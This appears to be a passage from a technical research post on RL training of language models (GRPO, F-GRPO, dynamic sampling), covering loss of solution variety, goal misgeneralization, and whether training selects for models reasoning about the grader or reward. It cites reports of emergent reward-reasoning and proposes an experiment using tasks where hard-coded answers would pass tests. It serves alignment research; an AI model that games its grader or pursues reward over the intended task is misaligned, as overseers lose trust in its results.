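The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 10 points in Pass@64 on the 2024 AIME problems. The larger DeepSeek model gained 10 points, but the paper's table shows a gain of 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The set has 30 problems, so these gains amount to three and four more problems solved, respectively.

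Pass@64 is only an indirect measure of variety among correct solutions. For a problem with success rate $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^{64}$, regardless of how the successes are divided among strategies. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a Pass@64 of 50% and the second almost 100%, even if each model produces only one correct solution to each problem it can solve.

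Lochab and colleagues also compared the equations in different correct solutions to the same problem, which is better evidence of variety. The share of expressions that appeared in only one solution averaged 0.182 with GRPO and 0.215 with UCPO. On AIME, the shares were 0.150 and 0.218. Every correct solution earned the same reward, so the extra variety comes from the rule that UCPO adds. A developer can therefore change the mix of solutions without changing the reward for correctness, but the comparison does not measure how much variety GRPO removed from the starting models.

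UCPO can also favor one motivation over another. It weights a correct response partly by the inverse of its probability, and longer responses usually have much lower probabilities. If each token contributes −0.3 to the log-probability, ten more tokens make a response about 20 times less likely. If a group has five correct responses and one is ten tokens longer than the others, UCPO at the published setting gives it almost twice the advantage of each of the others. Unless the implementation corrects for length, a motivation that leads to longer reasoning would gain even if it were no more reliable.

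### Missing the rare solution

A group can produce an update without containing any example of a rare correct solution. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ and produces the rare solution with probability $\tau$, then in groups of size $G$

$$\Pr(\text{mixed, rare solution absent})=(1-\tau)^G-(p-\tau)^G-(1-p)^G.$$

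The first term is the probability that no rollout uses the rare solution. The other two terms remove the cases where all rollouts succeed in more common ways or all of them fail. For groups of eight and a rare solution with 5% probability, the formula gives the following values.

| Success rate | Share of all groups that are mixed and miss it | Share of mixed groups that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.8% | 66.3% |
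| 99% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.56% | 69.8% |

As the policy saturates, groups with both correct and incorrect samples become rare, but dynamic sampling fills each batch with these mixed groups, and about 70% of them still lack the rare solution. The rare solution need not decline on average, because under the natural gradient its gains in the groups that contain it offset its losses in the others.

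Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct. Small groups of samples changed the policy slowly, and very large groups covered most correct outputs. With intermediate group sizes, the total success rate rose quickly, but most of the probability initially on correct outputs shifted to a smaller number of them. All correct outputs earned the same reward, so this concentration came from limited sampling and the way updates redistribute probability.

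Their remedy multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-\bar r)^\gamma$, where $\bar r$ is the group's success fraction. They chose $\gamma=0.5$ in seven of nine mathematics settings. The factor that scales GRPO's update, $\sqrt{\bar r(1-\bar r)}$, then becomes $\sqrt{\bar r}\,(1-\bar r)$. With seven successes in a group of eight, the new factor is 0.117, close to Dr. GRPO's 0.109 and far below GRPO's 0.331. With one success, it is 0.309, close to GRPO's 0.331. The method therefore behaves much like Dr. GRPO on nearly solved prompts and like GRPO on hard ones. The weight applies equally to successes and failures, so near saturation it slows selection for reliability as much as the growth of common solutions.

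Lochab and colleagues describe the work of Plyusov and colleagues as showing that easy prompts cause the strongest concentration. Plyusov and colleagues argue only that a high success fraction suggests the group already contains much of the policy's correct behavior. The earlier equations imply that very easy prompts concentrate the policy only weakly, because the leading solution's gain per group is proportional to the average standard deviation of the rewards, which is largest at a success rate of 50%.

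In language models, Plyusov and colleagues measured how training changed the probability of a fixed set of correct solutions that the starting model rarely produced. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the increase in the negative log-likelihood of these solutions, so a higher number means they became less likely.

| Method | Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Change on rare solutions |
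|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% | 0.46 |

Before training, the model had a Pass@1 of 10.9% and a Pass@256 of 70.5%. GRPO training with groups of eight made single attempts far more successful, but the trained model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts.

Much of F-GRPO's gain on mathematics may come from smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered GRPO's learning rate to match F-GRPO's average reduction in advantages, Pass@256 rose to 69.2%, recovering 5.1 of the 6.2 points F-GRPO had gained. On tasks outside mathematics, the lower learning rate recovered only 2.0 of 7.4 points, so smaller updates explain less of the gain there.

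Their maze experiment distinguishes Pass@256 from solution variety more clearly. Each maze has only one correct action sequence, so training cannot remove alternative solutions. Pass@256 with GRPO nevertheless ranged from 67.3% to 76.9% across group sizes, compared with 75.9% to 96.5% for F-GRPO at $\gamma=0.5$. A decline in Pass@256 can therefore mean that the policy has lost the ability to solve some mazes.

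Plyusov and colleagues also measured variety directly in language models, using GPT-5.1 as a judge. It rated the range of mathematical strategies as wider with F-GRPO than with GRPO on all four benchmarks assessed. Their experiments on a version of DAPO left out dynamic sampling, so they do not show how that filter affects this variety.

### Two goals that differ on a few levels

A policy may learn a mistaken goal because it earns as much reward as the intended one on most training levels. In the environment Cheese in the Corner, an agent can learn to go to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. The two goals lead to different behavior on levels where the cheese is elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varies the fraction of these levels and compares random sampling with methods that choose levels by regret.

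Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets. An agent that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there, but a lot when the cheese is elsewhere and within reach. A method that selects levels with high regret will therefore choose the distinguishing levels more often. This happened in the experiments, except with one regret estimator in the Keys and Chests environment.

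When 1% of the levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing, all regret-based methods led agents to pursue the cheese, and some did so at even lower fractions. In every environment, regret-based training prevented the mistaken goal at some fractions where random sampling produced it. The two goals earned equal reward on ordinary levels but not on average. If going to the corner earns nothing on distinguishing levels and both goals otherwise earn full reward, their average rewards differ by one percentage point when 1% of levels are distinguishing. The change in the learned goal therefore comes from a difference in reward, which the choice of levels amplifies.

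Dynamic sampling can amplify the same difference, but only if the policy sometimes pursues the intended goal. Suppose each rollout goes to either the cheese or the corner, 1% of levels are distinguishing, and rollouts that pursue the intended goal fail by accident 0.1% of the time. With groups of sixteen rollouts, the filter and the regret measure treat the distinguishing levels as follows.

| Rollouts that go to the cheese | Distinguishing levels in the filtered batch | Regret on a distinguishing level | Regret on an ordinary level |
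|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 8.6% | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.999 | 0.001 |

When only one rollout in a thousand goes to the cheese, all sixteen rollouts fail in nearly every group on a distinguishing level. Dynamic sampling discards these groups, so distinguishing levels are no more common in the filtered batch than in the original set. A regret-based method would instead keep choosing these levels, because their regret is nearly at its maximum. Choosing a level more often does not by itself produce an update in GRPO, but it gives the policy more chances to find the cheese and produce a group with both successes and failures.

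Regret also has to be estimated, and if the estimate of the best possible return is too high, a level that no policy could solve can appear to have high regret. Dynamic sampling needs no such estimate because it only checks the rewards in the group. If two goals earn the same reward on every level, neither method makes their rewards differ. Wanting the cheese and wanting the reward may be two such goals when the checker is correct.

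### Reasoning about reward during training

In their September 2025 work on training models not to scheme, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported cases of reasoning about reward that had emerged in training without anyone deliberately producing it. These cases show that language models can start to reason this way, but not whether training selects for it. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often such reasoning occurs at successive checkpoints, and the success rates of rollouts with and without it on the same prompts.

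Such a measurement has to account for response length. If every thousand tokens have a 1% chance of containing a remark about the grader, 1% of thousand-token responses will contain one, compared with 9.6% of ten-thousand-token responses. Reasoning about reward would then seem to become nearly ten times as common only because responses grew longer. It would be more informative, though harder, to count the rollouts in which this reasoning changes what the model does.

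If rollouts that mention the grader fail more often, the reason may be that the model thinks about the grader when it is stuck. GRPO would still make these mentions less common, even though they did not cause the failures, because its update depends only on which rollouts earn more reward. Researchers can therefore predict the immediate selection pressure from the correlation alone, but they need an intervention, such as forcing some rollouts to begin with a mention of the grader, to learn how these mentions affect performance.

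A success rate can level off well below one. If it stops at 70% on every prompt, 94% of groups of eight still contain both successes and failures. Further growth in reasoning about reward after that point would show that the growth does not depend on rising success, but would reveal little about saturation. To study saturation, researchers would have to track the reasoning on prompts whose success rates approach one.

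### From solution styles to motivations

The experiments on correct solutions are relevant to motivations to the extent that updates on different prompts shift the policy's motivations in the same direction. Suppose a policy trains on 10,000 problems, and on each one it independently settles on a solution driven by motivation A or motivation B, with equal probability. The solutions to each problem lose their variety, but A's overall share stays close to 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the choice instead depends on a disposition shared across problems, the solutions to all of them would shift toward the same motivation.

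When problems share a disposition, sampling noise also averages out across them, but self-reinforcement does not. If A is more common than B on most problems and ordinary-gradient dynamics apply, training on each of those problems makes A more common on the others too. The collapse of solution styles therefore makes the same process plausible for motivations, but its size depends on how the network shares information between prompts, which measures of solution variety do not capture.

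A model can also change its motivation without changing its solutions. Two rollouts may contain the same equations, one after a remark about helping the user and the other after a remark about satisfying the grader. Comparing only the equations would miss this difference. A model may also switch from algebra to trial and error while pursuing the same goal.

### Tracking two motivations through saturation

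A more direct test of the predictions would track two labeled motivations as success rates approach one, with and without dynamic sampling. An experimenter could first fine-tune a small language model to begin each response with one of two short statements of purpose, one about solving the task and one about earning reward. The rest of the training examples would be the same for both, so that neither motivation is initially paired with better solutions. The statements would be equally long, and the reward would depend only on the answer.

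A label could be an empty phrase, so before reinforcement learning the experimenter should check that different labels predict different behavior on held-out tasks, such as programming tasks whose tests would accept a hard-coded answer. These tasks have to stay out of training because they would give one motivation a reward advantage. If the labels do not predict behavior, the experiment is about how responses open rather than about motivations.

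Matching the failure rates exactly would be difficult. If both motivations fail about 1% of the time, measuring the difference between them to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 80,000 rollouts of each. Creating a known difference is easier: the checker can randomly reject a small extra fraction of B's correct answers. The policy could not remove this difference by getting better at the tasks, because the checker would still reject some of B's correct answers.

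Runs with equal failure rates should start from several different shares of A. The main explanations then predict different results.

| What moves the shares | A starts at 20% | A starts at 50% | A starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small reward advantage for A | Rises on average | Rises on average | Rises on average |
| Self-reinforcement of the common motivation | Tends to fall | Either one gains | Tends to rise |
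| Sampling noise alone | No average direction | No average direction | No average direction |
| KL penalty toward a 50% reference | Tends to rise | No average direction | Tends to fall |

The predictions apply to changes in the log-odds and assume that only one mechanism acts at a time. The main runs should have no KL penalty or entropy bonus, and separate runs should add each of them. Each condition needs several runs from the same starting model.

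The smaller the reward difference, the more rollouts the experiment needs. If groups contain sixteen rollouts, A and B have equal shares, the success rate is 99.9% and B fails three times as often as A, the expected push exceeds three standard deviations of the sampling noise after about 40 mixed groups, or about 39,000 rollouts. If the gap between their failure rates is only a tenth of the average failure rate, it takes roughly 3,800 mixed groups and 3.9 million rollouts, which is realistic only for a small model with short responses. These figures assume the simple choice between A and B with plain gradient steps, and they leave out the error in measuring the shares.

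The filtered and unfiltered runs should use the same starting models, prompts and learning rate. The experimenter would compare them after equal numbers of rollouts and again after equal numbers of updates. With plain gradient steps, filtering should leave the push toward the more reliable motivation about the same per rollout but make it larger per update. Repeating the runs with AdamW would show how much its rescaling changes this.

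Each checkpoint should record the shares of A and B, the success rate of each on every prompt, and the number of mixed groups so far. Plotting the log-odds against the number of mixed groups would show whether a flat period means selection has stopped or failures have become rare. The last part of the experiment should use only prompts on which the policy no longer fails, even in very large samples. If A's share still changes during this part, the experimenter can switch off momentum and weight decay and check whether updates from other prompts are still reaching the model.
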